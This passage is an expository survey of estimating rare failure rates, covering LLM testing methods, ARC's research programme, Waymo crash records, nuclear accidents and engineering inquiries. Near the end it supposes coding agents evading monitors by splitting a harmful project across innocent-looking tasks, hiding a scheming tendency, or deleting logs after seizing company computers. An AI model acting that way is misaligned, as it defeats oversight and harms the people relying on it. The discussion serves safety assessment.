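The first two rows are real cases of the password problem. In the first, the amplified model never wrote the code that made the fine-tuned model fail, and importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low. The upper end of its 95% interval was only 2% of the directly counted rate. In the second, one unusual failure with a large weight accounted for the whole estimate. A tester could not tell which row applied, because calculating the share in the second column requires a collection of the real system's failures.

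ALE did better in those rows, but its estimate was eight times too low in the third row and five times too high in the fourth. Its estimates in two of the one-line cases were also off by more than a factor of three. No theorem guarantees that the line stays straight between the amplified model and the real one. If the real model's failures include a kind that amplification barely affects, the line will tend to pass below the true rate.

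ALE also requires a fine-tuning step that changed the failure rate, and the model's full token probabilities before and after that step. It returns no estimate if more than half of the amplified outputs fail. Reichherzer and colleagues tested it only on Qwen3-8B, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code that a parser or an executable test could check for failures.

### Forecasting the riskiest query

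A developer who has tried only 900 queries may also want to know how bad the worst of 90,000 will be. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics for such questions. Engineers use it to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river levels.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, applied it to language models. A single answer only shows whether a query succeeded in drawing out harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues instead measure the probability *p* that the query would do so, which can be informative even if it is tiny. They convert *p* to a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), and assume that among the riskiest queries

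log(share of queries scoring above ψ) = *a*ψ + *b*

The theory predicts this straight line for one common family of distributions, called the Gumbel family. Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and then extend the line.

With a line like this, log *p* for the riskiest query shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose a test of 1,000 queries suggests the first two rows here:

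| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one draws out the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1 in 60 |

The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast reduces it by a third twice more. A modest error in the data matters more as the forecast gets longer. If the second row had been 1 in 20,000, the last would be about 1 in 160.

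For their main experiments, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability that a Claude model would answer a query with one particular sentence of instructions, which is quick to compute. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, they came within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time. Across tests of 100 to 1,000 queries and deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, they came that close 72% of the time.

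The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, those that missed by more than a factor of ten missed by a factor of more than 3,000 on average, so the forecasts seem to be either fairly good or very bad.

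The probability of one exact sentence is also a narrow measure of harm, because a model can word the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in the answer. In 75% of cases, they correctly forecast whether the riskiest query would succeed more than half the time.

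All this assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to the model and that users find new uses for it. They also suggest that the line could extend to billions of queries, but none of their experiments went more than a few powers of ten beyond the test. The ten highest scores can't show whether the tail keeps its shape that far out, and Bahadur and Savage's theorem relies on the same limitation.

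Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their reworded requests and found it reliable. Their task was easier because they used 30% of the rewordings to predict the other 70%, so the deployment was little more than twice the size of the test. They also split the rewordings at random, so versions of the same request probably appeared in both groups.

### A benchmark with known answers

These methods are hard to judge without knowing the true failure rates. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduces a benchmark where those rates can be measured. It uses three very small language models, with one, two and four layers, and random text generated by simple rules, such as strings of Spanish words. A model "fails" when its top choice for the next token is one particular token. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to find tokens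 with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, then gave each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

Two of the methods for estimating how often a model outputs a particular rare token use importance sampling, searching for inputs that make the token more likely. A third, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, doesn't need an example of an input that produces the token. It records the model's final internal activations on ordinary inputs and splits each one into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones, and counts how many would produce the token. This is valid only if the two parts are independent, which being uncorrelated doesn't guarantee.

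Importance sampling performed best, and all three methods beat plain sampling. But Wu and Hilton see a limit to any method that must find a failure before estimating its probability. For example, if a program scrambles its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random makes it easy to estimate how often that output occurs.

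*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses the same benchmark but rates importance sampling less favorably than Wu and Hilton did. Before scoring the methods, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each one's estimates using a curve fitted to the true probabilities, but a real tester would not know those probabilities. Without that adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that triggered them. Quadratic Logit Decomposition never returned zero but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens.

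Parulekar and Liu tried a third approach, multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. To estimate a chance of 1 in a million, a tester could start with 1,000 random cases and keep the 100 that come closest to failing. The tester then copies and varies these to make 1,000 new cases that are at least as close, and repeats the process. If each round keeps a tenth of the cases and those kept in the sixth round are all failures, the estimate is (1/10)^6, or 1 in a million. Parulekar and Liu varied the model's internal activations instead of its text, which is harder to vary in small steps.

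Parulekar and Liu's method was more accurate than Quadratic Logit Decomposition when they penalised errors in both directions about equally, apart from a near tie on the two-layer model. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety team could reasonably prefer a method with that tendency, but the tendency does not guarantee an upper bound, so the next estimate may still be too low. Parulekar and Liu attributed their worst underestimates to their assumption that activations follow a bell-like distribution, which did not match the real tail.

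### Calculating a rate from the network itself

Wu and Hilton worked at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which aims to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a network's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the idea with a catastrophe that happens only if three conditions hold at once. Suppose each condition holds on 1 input in a million, and testers can tell from the network's structure that the three are independent. The chance of all three is then 1 in 10¹⁸. Testers could work this out from about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around 10¹⁸.

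The estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If one type of input triggers all three together, the true rate could be as high as 1 in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Knight and Leveson's experiment with student programmers showed the danger of assuming independence. ARC wants to determine whether the conditions are independent from an explanation of the network, rather than assume that they are. The explanation might be as large as the network and just as unintelligible to people, so an algorithm would have to process it.

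The Alignment Research Center first tried to model the activations one layer at a time, and its paper *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* explains why that fails in general. For example, a network's first layer might compute some complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might compute the same function again and check whether the two answers agree. They always do, but a method that doesn't keep track of where the first answer came from treats the two as independent coin tosses and estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

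The best results so far are for much simpler networks. The Alignment Research Center's May 2026 post *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a way to estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic type of neural network, without running it. The method starts with the averages, variances and higher-order correlations of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It sometimes estimated a rare event's probability to within 30% when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with similar computing power.

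The underlying paper, *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), compares ARC's method with four others. Once an event is rarer than one in the number of samples, even a method that always answers "zero" beats plain sampling. This is because a sampler that happens to see the event once will greatly overestimate its rate, which adds more error than ignoring the event. ARC's method beat both plain sampling and always answering "zero", as well as two methods that extrapolated from sampled averages and variances.

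These networks were untrained, with random weights. Training creates structure that the method doesn't track, so ARC can't yet use the method to estimate the rate of any failure in a working language model. The critique *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also argues that an explanation of limited size that concentrates on what makes the model perform well may leave out a rare tendency to scheme, because that tendency contributes nothing to performance.

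Paul Christiano, who returned in 2026 to run ARC, gives the programme about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make the researchers' work obsolete. In *Returning to ARC*, he argues that the programme is worth pursuing because success would greatly reduce the risk of losing control of AI. He adds that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance of finding out within six to twelve months.

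### Accelerated driving tests

Developers of self-driving cars use importance sampling too. A simulated car could drive for a very long time in ordinary traffic before meeting danger, so engineers make the surrounding drivers cut in or brake hard more often. They reweight each crash by how likely real drivers are to behave that way. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding cars to choose when to make such moves and reported tests 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving.

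The weights are less certain for simulated driving than for language models, whose token probabilities are known exactly. Engineers have to use recorded traffic to estimate how likely a human driver is to cut in with two metres to spare, and the recordings contain few examples of the rarest manoeuvres. If their model makes a dangerous manoeuvre ten times too rare, the estimated rate of crashes that follow it will also be ten times too low, however many miles they simulate. The estimated crash rate can also be too low if the simulator leaves out something that confuses the car's sensors.

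### The price of a guarantee

Most of these methods produce an estimate, sometimes with a margin of error, but the margin usually doesn't account for the chance that the method's main assumption is false. Importance sampling can be made to give a guaranteed bound, but it then needs about as many samples as direct testing.

Suppose the testers toss a coin to assign each of 1,000 tasks to either the real agent or the altered one. No output can be more than twice as likely from the real agent as from this mixture, so no weight can exceed 2. If no password leak occurs in the 1,000 tasks, then by the rule of three the mixture's leak rate is below 3 in 1,000 with 95% confidence. The real agent's rate is at most twice the mixture's, so its bound is 6 in 1,000, however the altered agent behaves. If the real agent had run all 1,000 tasks without a leak, the bound would have been 3 in 1,000.

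Angell and colleagues mix the models at every token, so their method does not give a useful bound of this kind. With equal shares, the weight can double with each token, so it could reach about a million for a 20-token answer.

If someone could prove that the altered agent commits every kind of serious failure at least 100 times as often as the real one, a thousand clean runs of the altered agent would put the real agent's rate below 3 in 100,000, a much better bound. Such a proof would be hard, because in the experiments on whole functions, amplification by reversing the fine-tune made some failures common and missed others entirely.

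Testers also have to decide in advance what counts as a failure. Reichherzer and colleagues relied on a parser or a test program, Jones and colleagues on a sentence or a keyword, and Wu and Hilton on a single token. ARC's plan requires a "catastrophe detector" that recognises any disastrous action, and ARC concedes that nobody yet knows how to build one. Its default idea is to have a weaker, trusted AI system check the stronger one's actions, but the stronger system might find a harmful action that the checker would not recognise.

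A person reading the results of an ordinary test can notice a failure that nobody had thought of. Amplification makes this less likely because it pushes the system towards the failures that the testers chose. Steering an agent towards deleting files could give a very good estimate of how often the unsteered agent deletes them, but no estimate of how often it sends money to the wrong account.

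## What the operating records of deployed systems show

Once a system is in public use, nobody has to guess its operational profile, because every trial comes from real use. Real use also produces failures that no tester thought to look for. Self-driving cars have an unusually detailed public record. When they had driven little more than a million miles, statisticians worked out how long that record would need to be to bound their failure rate.

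### How many miles it takes to bound a death rate

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, asked how far self-driving cars would have to go to show that they do no worse. They treated miles as i.i.d. trials and applied the zero-failure calculation:

ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and nobody could die on the way. Harder questions take longer, though injuries are common enough to make them manageable:

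| Aim, at 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Show a rate no worse than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| Estimate a rate equal to human drivers' to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| Show a rate that is 20% better than human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million |

The last row shows the miles needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating the improvement if the cars really are 20% better. For deaths, a 50% chance would take about 5 billion miles. If the cars were only 5% better, an 80% chance would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for the same fleet.

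Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not establish the death rate of self-driving cars by test-driving them before selling them. Lorenzo Strigini, whose work with Littlewood reached a similar conclusion about software, defends the argument in a message quoted in Jones's *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). He points out that the argument assumes neither the car nor its use changes, and that it applies when accident-free driving is the only evidence of safety.

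RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) suggests that releasing driverless cars early, rather than waiting for proof that they are safe, might improve them faster and save more lives overall, although a bad crash could turn the public against them.

### What Waymo's 271 million miles settle

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly Kalra and Paddock's minimum. Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers in the same cities. Its figures imply the following counts, and the intervals come from treating the human rates as exact:

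| Severity of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

For all three severities, the difference is far too large to be due to chance. The last row is less certain than it looks, because Waymo relies on police reports to identify serious injuries and marks a crash as "unknown" if it can't get the report. But about 40 serious crashes would have to be missing for the confidence interval to include no improvement.

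An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, supports the general picture. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) examined about 50 million driverless Waymo miles up to the end of 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than with human drivers. The rate of all reportable crashes ranged from 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix to 4% above it in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

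Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough to detect a difference. At the 2013 national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have had about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound would be 1.10, slightly above the human rate. One death would raise the bound to 1.75, and two to 2.32. The record therefore does not meet Kalra and Paddock's test, whatever the number of deaths.

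Waymo could soon have driven enough miles to show that its death rate is below the national one. If its true rate is 80% lower, similar to its reduction in injuries, 580 million miles would give it an 87% chance of showing this. At its average pace since the end of 2024, it would reach that distance in about two more years.

As self-driving cars have covered more miles, their records have supported conclusions about increasingly severe crashes. By 2016, Google's project, which later became Waymo, had driven 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. Researchers found signs of fewer property-damage crashes but could conclude nothing about injuries. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) describes its analysis of 56.7 million miles as the first to reach statistical conclusions about serious injuries and airbag crashes.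 The miles that may eventually resolve the question of deaths are being driven with paying passengers on public roads, so Kalra and Paddock were right that the cars would be deployed before the question was answered.

### Which human drivers to compare with

Waymo compares its cars with the average for all drivers, including those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Sober, attentive drivers would be a harder standard, but nobody can calculate their crash rate per mile because nobody knows how many miles they drive.

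Crash rates vary widely by location. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. Waymo adjusts for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. The comparison also excludes freeways and includes no cities with appreciable snow. Excellent results on Phoenix streets therefore put no bound on the crash rate in a Minnesota winter.

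Crash rates also depend on whether crashes or vehicles are counted. The average American crash involves 1.8 vehicles, so there are 1.9 reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. Waymo's rate includes every crash involving one of its cars, even if another car caused it, so it is comparable to the 3.3. If it were compared with the 1.9, a Waymo that crashed as often as the average driver would appear to crash almost twice as often.

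Kalra and Paddock add that the fatality rate for human drivers is also an estimate and changes over time. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, largely because cars became safer. Swiss Re, an insurer that has worked with Waymo, tested how much newer cars affect the comparison by comparing insurance claims over 25 million Waymo miles with those of the newest human-driven cars. Waymo's rate of injury claims was 90% lower than that of the newest cars and 92% lower than that of all human-driven cars.

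These choices could overturn a narrow result, but the result for serious injuries isn't narrow. The interval for serious crashes would include no difference only if the benchmark group were more than six times safer than the average driver. That margin makes a recent claim about New York surprising. According to Miller, who writes the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, a group called Impact NYC reported that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than the city's for-hire vehicles but significantly more serious or fatal ones. Miller rejects the claim. Waymo has about one serious crash per 90 million miles, and the average driver in its cities has one per 5 million. For the claim to be true, New York's taxi and Uber drivers would need a lower rate than Waymo's. It seems likelier that Impact NYC defines "serious" differently.

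*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026), published in January, is still correct about deaths, but its scepticism is now hard to defend for injuries on the streets where Waymo operates.

### Whether minor crashes predict fatal ones

Extrapolating from 82% fewer injuries to roughly 82% fewer deaths assumes that deaths are about the same share of injuries for automated vehicles as for human drivers.

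In Waymo's own figures, the share of injury crashes that cause a serious injury or a death is lower for its cars than for human drivers. For human drivers it is 5.7% (58 of 1,024). At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but three were. If the true shares were equal, a gap that large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The mix of crashes explains some of this. Waymo has 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. These make up nearly half of Waymo's total, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag, and found that serious mistakes by other drivers were strikingly common.

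In this case the extrapolation was too pessimistic, but it could also be too optimistic. A car that handles ordinary traffic well but fails to recognise one kind of obstacle at speed would have few minor crashes and some terrible ones. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make a related objection to another popular proxy, the number of times a human driver has to take over from the software. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, they argue that a fall in takeovers helps a company plan its testing but can't directly support a safety claim.

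Waymo also cites simulations in which its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the Waymo software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence that the software avoids the mistakes that kill people now. But the sample contains only crashes that human drivers had, so it excludes any kind of fatal crash that only a self-driving car would cause.

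### One record, many versions of the software

Waymo's cars drove the 271 million miles on many releases of its software. Waymo pools the data from these releases, as researchers pool data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems to see whether the technology works. Splitting the record by release would leave too few miles in each part.

Pooling data across releases is reasonable for judging whether the whole programme has reduced injuries, but it gives much weaker evidence about the current release. Suppose the current release has driven 20 million miles with no serious crashes or deaths. On that evidence alone, its rate of serious crashes could be as high as 0.15 per million miles, not far below the human average of 0.21. Its death rate could be as high as 15 per 100 million miles, about 14 times the national rate.

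A bad release could also go unnoticed in the average. If one version drove 1% of the miles and had ten times the human rate of serious crashes, it would have caused about six such crashes, and Waymo's overall reduction in serious crashes would still have been about 85%.

Zhao and colleagues give one argument for treating the failure rate as constant despite software updates. A car may have a simple safety system, separate from the machine learning, that stops the car when something goes wrong. If that system prevents most accidents and does not change, updates to the rest of the software may matter less. They call this only a first approximation, because each update changes which mistakes the safety system has to catch. For a major update or a move to another country, they model the failure rates before and after the change separately. Waymo says it evaluates each new release against set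 criteria before using it, so its confidence in the latest version rests mainly on those checks.

### Logs that leave out the type of failure

An operating record also has to contain the right details. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, study a monitor that checks a self-driving car's plans and can intervene. The monitor can fail by braking when there is no danger or by missing a danger, but some logs record only that it failed.

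Like Salako and Zhao's analysis of correlated tests, theirs uses the least favourable prior. The assessor starts out 90% confident that the monitor fails on no more than about 1 in 9 billion decisions, and believes that each type of failure has a probability of at least 10⁻¹⁵. After a long enough run without failures, the assessor reaches 95% confidence in some upper bound on the failure rate. Records that omit the type of failure don't affect this result, because the run has no failures to classify.

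If the monitor then fails once after a first run of about 900 billion decisions, an assessor who does not know the type needs roughly another 10 billion decisions without failure to get back to 95% confidence, while one who knows it needs about 10 trillion.

A good monitor might fail almost entirely in one way. A sceptic can suppose, for example, that it brakes needlessly once in 9 billion decisions but misses a danger only once in 10¹⁵. If the log records only "a failure", needless braking explains it easily. If the log records a missed danger, the sceptic has much more reason to think the monitor is bad, because a good monitor is about 100,000 times less likely to miss a danger than to brake needlessly. If the assessor can't rule out that a good monitor never misses a danger, one missed danger reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no finite run without failures restores it.

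These are worst cases under invented targets, and an assessor with a more detailed prior might need far less evidence. A method can make conservative assumptions about the prior and still make optimistic ones about the data. When a log doesn't record types, Salako and Muhammad repeat the calculation for every possible combination of types and use the worst answer.

Public crash data for self-driving cars also have gaps. Companies must report crashes to the federal regulator, but not how far their cars have driven. Only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company. IIHS also had to remove hundreds of duplicate reports and judge, case by case, which crashes a person would have reported to the police. It counted only 22% of the 736 public-road crashes with the automation engaged as ones a person would have reported. IIHS concludes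 that the present system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion.

### Reactor-years and core damage

Nuclear power has a much longer record, and engineers predicted its accident rate before most of that record existed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so if the estimate held everywhere, there should have been about one core melt.

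How badly the prediction did depends on what people count:

| What is counted | Number | Observed rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least that many if the prediction were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 1 in 6,700 | 8% |
| Reactors damaged in those accidents | 5 | 1 in 4,000 | 0.4% |
| Accidents, including three partial melts at Fermi 1 and Saint-Laurent | 6 | 1 in 3,300 | 0.06% |

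The second row exaggerates the evidence against the prediction because its five meltdowns were not independent. One tsunami caused the three at Fukushima. An estimate of total damage should still count all five. The third row adds accidents in 1966, 1969 and 1980 that melted a small part of the fuel. These belong in the count only if the question is about any melting, rather than severe accidents.

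The choice of reactors matters just as much. The study analysed American plants, and Chernobyl had a Soviet design that no Western regulator had licensed. American commercial reactors of the type in the study have had one core-damage accident, Three Mile Island, in roughly 5,000 reactor-years. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000 reactor-years, there would be a 22% chance of at least one such accident in that time, so the American record is compatible with the prediction. Critics can reply that any technology will look safe if analysts exclude each accident because its cause was unusual, since the next accident will probably have an unusual cause too.

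Operators also changed their plants after each accident, so the older reactor-years are a poor guide to today's risk, like miles driven on old software. Some newer designs have predicted core-damage frequencies below one in a million per reactor-year. Even 20,000 reactor-years without an accident would give an upper bound of about 1 in 6,700 per reactor-year, which is far too high to confirm such a prediction, although accidents could refute it.

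### Tens of millions of coding tasks

OpenAI has reported a similar record for the AI coding agents it uses internally. It monitored tens of millions of trajectories, each the full sequence of an agent's actions on a task, and reported none at the highest level of severity.

If the number was 30 million and the monitor catches everything, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 10 million per trajectory, which is very low by the standards of AI testing. But a monitor can miss failures. If it detects only 1 in 100 of the worst cases, the bound rises to 1 in 100,000, and if it detects none of them, there is no bound.

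Cases that the monitor flags at lower severity levels are evidence that it can detect some problems, but they are weak evidence of how well it works at the top level, where an agent might be trying to avoid notice. The choice of unit also matters, because a monitor that grades each trajectory separately would miss a harmful project that an agent spread over a hundred tasks, each innocent when read alone.

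Even with a perfect monitor, the upper bound on the chance of at least one severe case in the next 30 million trajectories is 95%. That bound assumes the same models will do the same work for the same people, but OpenAI's engineers are unlikely to use an agent exactly as its customers do. The models also change, so only part of the record covers the newest one. Finding no severe cases is good evidence that the worst kind of failure was not common in the work OpenAI monitored, provided the monitor can recognise it.

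A log also has to survive the failure it is supposed to record. An agent that took control of the company's computers could delete the log, and a bad enough failure might leave nobody to read it.

### Records that only survivors can keep

Suppose 1,000 firms each use an agent that has a 10% chance of ruining the firm every year. After five years, about 590 firms are left. A researcher who surveys them will find about 2,950 years of use with no ruinous failures, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 1,000 per year. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound is about a hundred times lower than the true rate because the survey could only include firms that had survived.

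A register of bankruptcies would solve the problem, because someone outside the firms keeps it. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, nobody is outside. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined this case in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). Let *P* be the probability that a catastrophe happens during some period, and *Q* the probability that observers survive it. Among histories that still contain observers, the share with a catastrophe in their past is

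*PQ* / (1 − *P* + *PQ*)

If a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening and observers have a 10% chance of surviving it, only 9% of surviving observers will find it in their records. Anyone who takes that share as the probability of the catastrophe will underestimate it more than fivefold. If no observer can survive the catastrophe, none will ever find one in their records, however likely it was.

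In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes that this biases the estimate. The dispute is about whether survivors may count their own survival as evidence. If they may, the probability of being alive with a clean record is 1 − *P*, which is higher when the risk is low, and they can reason from the record as an outsider would. If they must take their survival as given and *Q* is zero, a clean record is certain for every value of *P*, so they learn nothing about *P* from it.

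Some evidence is unaffected by the dispute over whether survivors can treat their record as an outsider would. The Moon's craters, for example, record asteroid impacts whether or not anyone on Earth survived them. AI has no such outside record, but the dispute may not matter much in practice because the history of capable AI agents is so short. Even if survivors can treat their record that way, five years without a global catastrophe give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the annual chance of one.

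## What accident reports reveal about earlier assurances

An operating record shows how often a system has failed, while an accident inquiry studies one failure closely, including what the people responsible had believed about the system and why. Official inquiries into three engineering disasters show how assurances of safety go wrong, and AI developers have begun to publish similar reports about their agents.

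### The Space Shuttle Challenger

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings meant to seal a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters. The physicist Richard Feynman sat on the Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident, and wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

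The managers' figure could not have come from the shuttle's own record. Before the Challenger accident, NASA had flown 24 missions without losing a shuttle, which gives a 95% upper bound of about 12% on the loss rate. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles, Challenger and Columbia, in 135 flights.

| Result | Chance if the loss rate is 1 in 100 | Chance if it is 1 in 100,000 |
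|---|---|---|
| No loss in the first 24 flights | 79% | 99.98% |
| At least one loss in the first 25 | 22% | 0.025% |
| At least two losses in 135 | 39% | 0.0001% |

The 24 successful flights before Challenger was lost were almost as likely under the engineers' figure as under the managers', so they gave little reason to prefer the managers' figure. After the loss on the 25th flight, the record favoured the engineers' figure by nearly 800 to 1. The shuttle's final record gives a two-sided 95% interval of 1 in 560 to 1 in 19 for the failure rate per flight. NASA redesigned the boosters after Challenger, so this interval describes an average over different versions of the shuttle.

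By 1986, NASA's range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 24. Feynman thought a mature design might fail once in 50 flights, or slightly less than once in 100 with special care, and each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters. NASA officials replied that the rockets in the count carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether they meant it was close to 1 or ought to be.

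There had also been warning signs on several successful flights. Hot gas had eroded their O-rings, although the design allowed for no erosion. On one flight the erosion reached a third of the way through a ring's radius. Officials claimed "a safety factor of three" because, in an experiment, a ring had failed only when cut a full radius deep. Feynman compared this to finding a bridge beam cracked a third of the way through and calling the bridge safe because it had not collapsed.

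Officials also had a formula for predicting erosion, but some of the data behind it were twice the predicted values. They wrongly assumed that erosion would stay within its past range, even though nobody understood why it varied.

NASA had also loosened its definition of failure. The FAA counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure when it certified engines. When cracks appeared in the shuttle's main engines, NASA proposed to count only a completely broken blade, and by that definition no engine had ever failed. A statistician given only the failure count would have calculated a bound from zero failures.

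### Ariane 5

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the units that measured the rocket's position and movement. Their design was nearly the same as on the older Ariane 4, where the software had worked well. Ariane 5 carried two identical units in case one broke down.

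The error was in a routine that aligned each unit before launch. On Ariane 4, engineers had let it keep running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so they could quickly restart a countdown that stopped at the last moment. Ariane 5 didn't need this feature, but they kept it, apparently because they saw no reason to change working software. The routine converted a number related to horizontal speed into a format that cannot hold values above 32,767.

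Ariane 5 had a much higher horizontal speed early in its flight than Ariane 4, so the number became too large. The software then shut the unit down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had shut down for the same reason less than a tenth of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

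Engineers had looked for this kind of error, identified seven variables that might overflow, and protected four. They left the other three unprotected partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed those values were physically limited or had a large safety margin. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had checked this belief against trajectory data. The project's partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the specification for the inertial reference units, so no test of the units used it. Simulations of the whole flight used specially written software in place of the real units.

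A ground test with simulated signals would have exposed the fault in Ariane 5. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board concluded that there was "a definite risk" in assuming that previous use on Ariane 4 had validated the equipment. Another hundred successful Ariane 4 flights would have tightened the bound on that rocket's failure rate without providing evidence about Ariane 5, because the conversion that always worked on Ariane 4's trajectory failed on Ariane 5's.

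The backup gave no protection because it ran the same software. The Board found that the Ariane programme had prepared only for random hardware failures, which a backup can handle, and regarded software as correct until someone showed otherwise. It recommended assuming instead that software is faulty until it has been shown to be correct.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS, a new automatic function that could move the tailplane to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time and could activate repeatedly.

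Before certification, Boeing classified an unintended activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic flight-control software, in normal flight as a "major" failure condition. The FAA's scale allows a major condition about once in 100,000 flight hours, which is 10,000 times as often as a catastrophic one. Indonesia's accident investigators found that the classification also meant Boeing did not have to do the more rigorous failure analysis required for a hazardous or catastrophic condition. The rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply, because Boeing had not classified the result as catastrophic.

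Boeing based the classification on simulator tests and on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the problem. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that these tests moved the tailplane without simulating a faulty sensor. In the real accidents, the faulty sensor also set off a stall warning and alerts about airspeed and altitude, and the crews had to work out what was wrong while dealing with these warnings.

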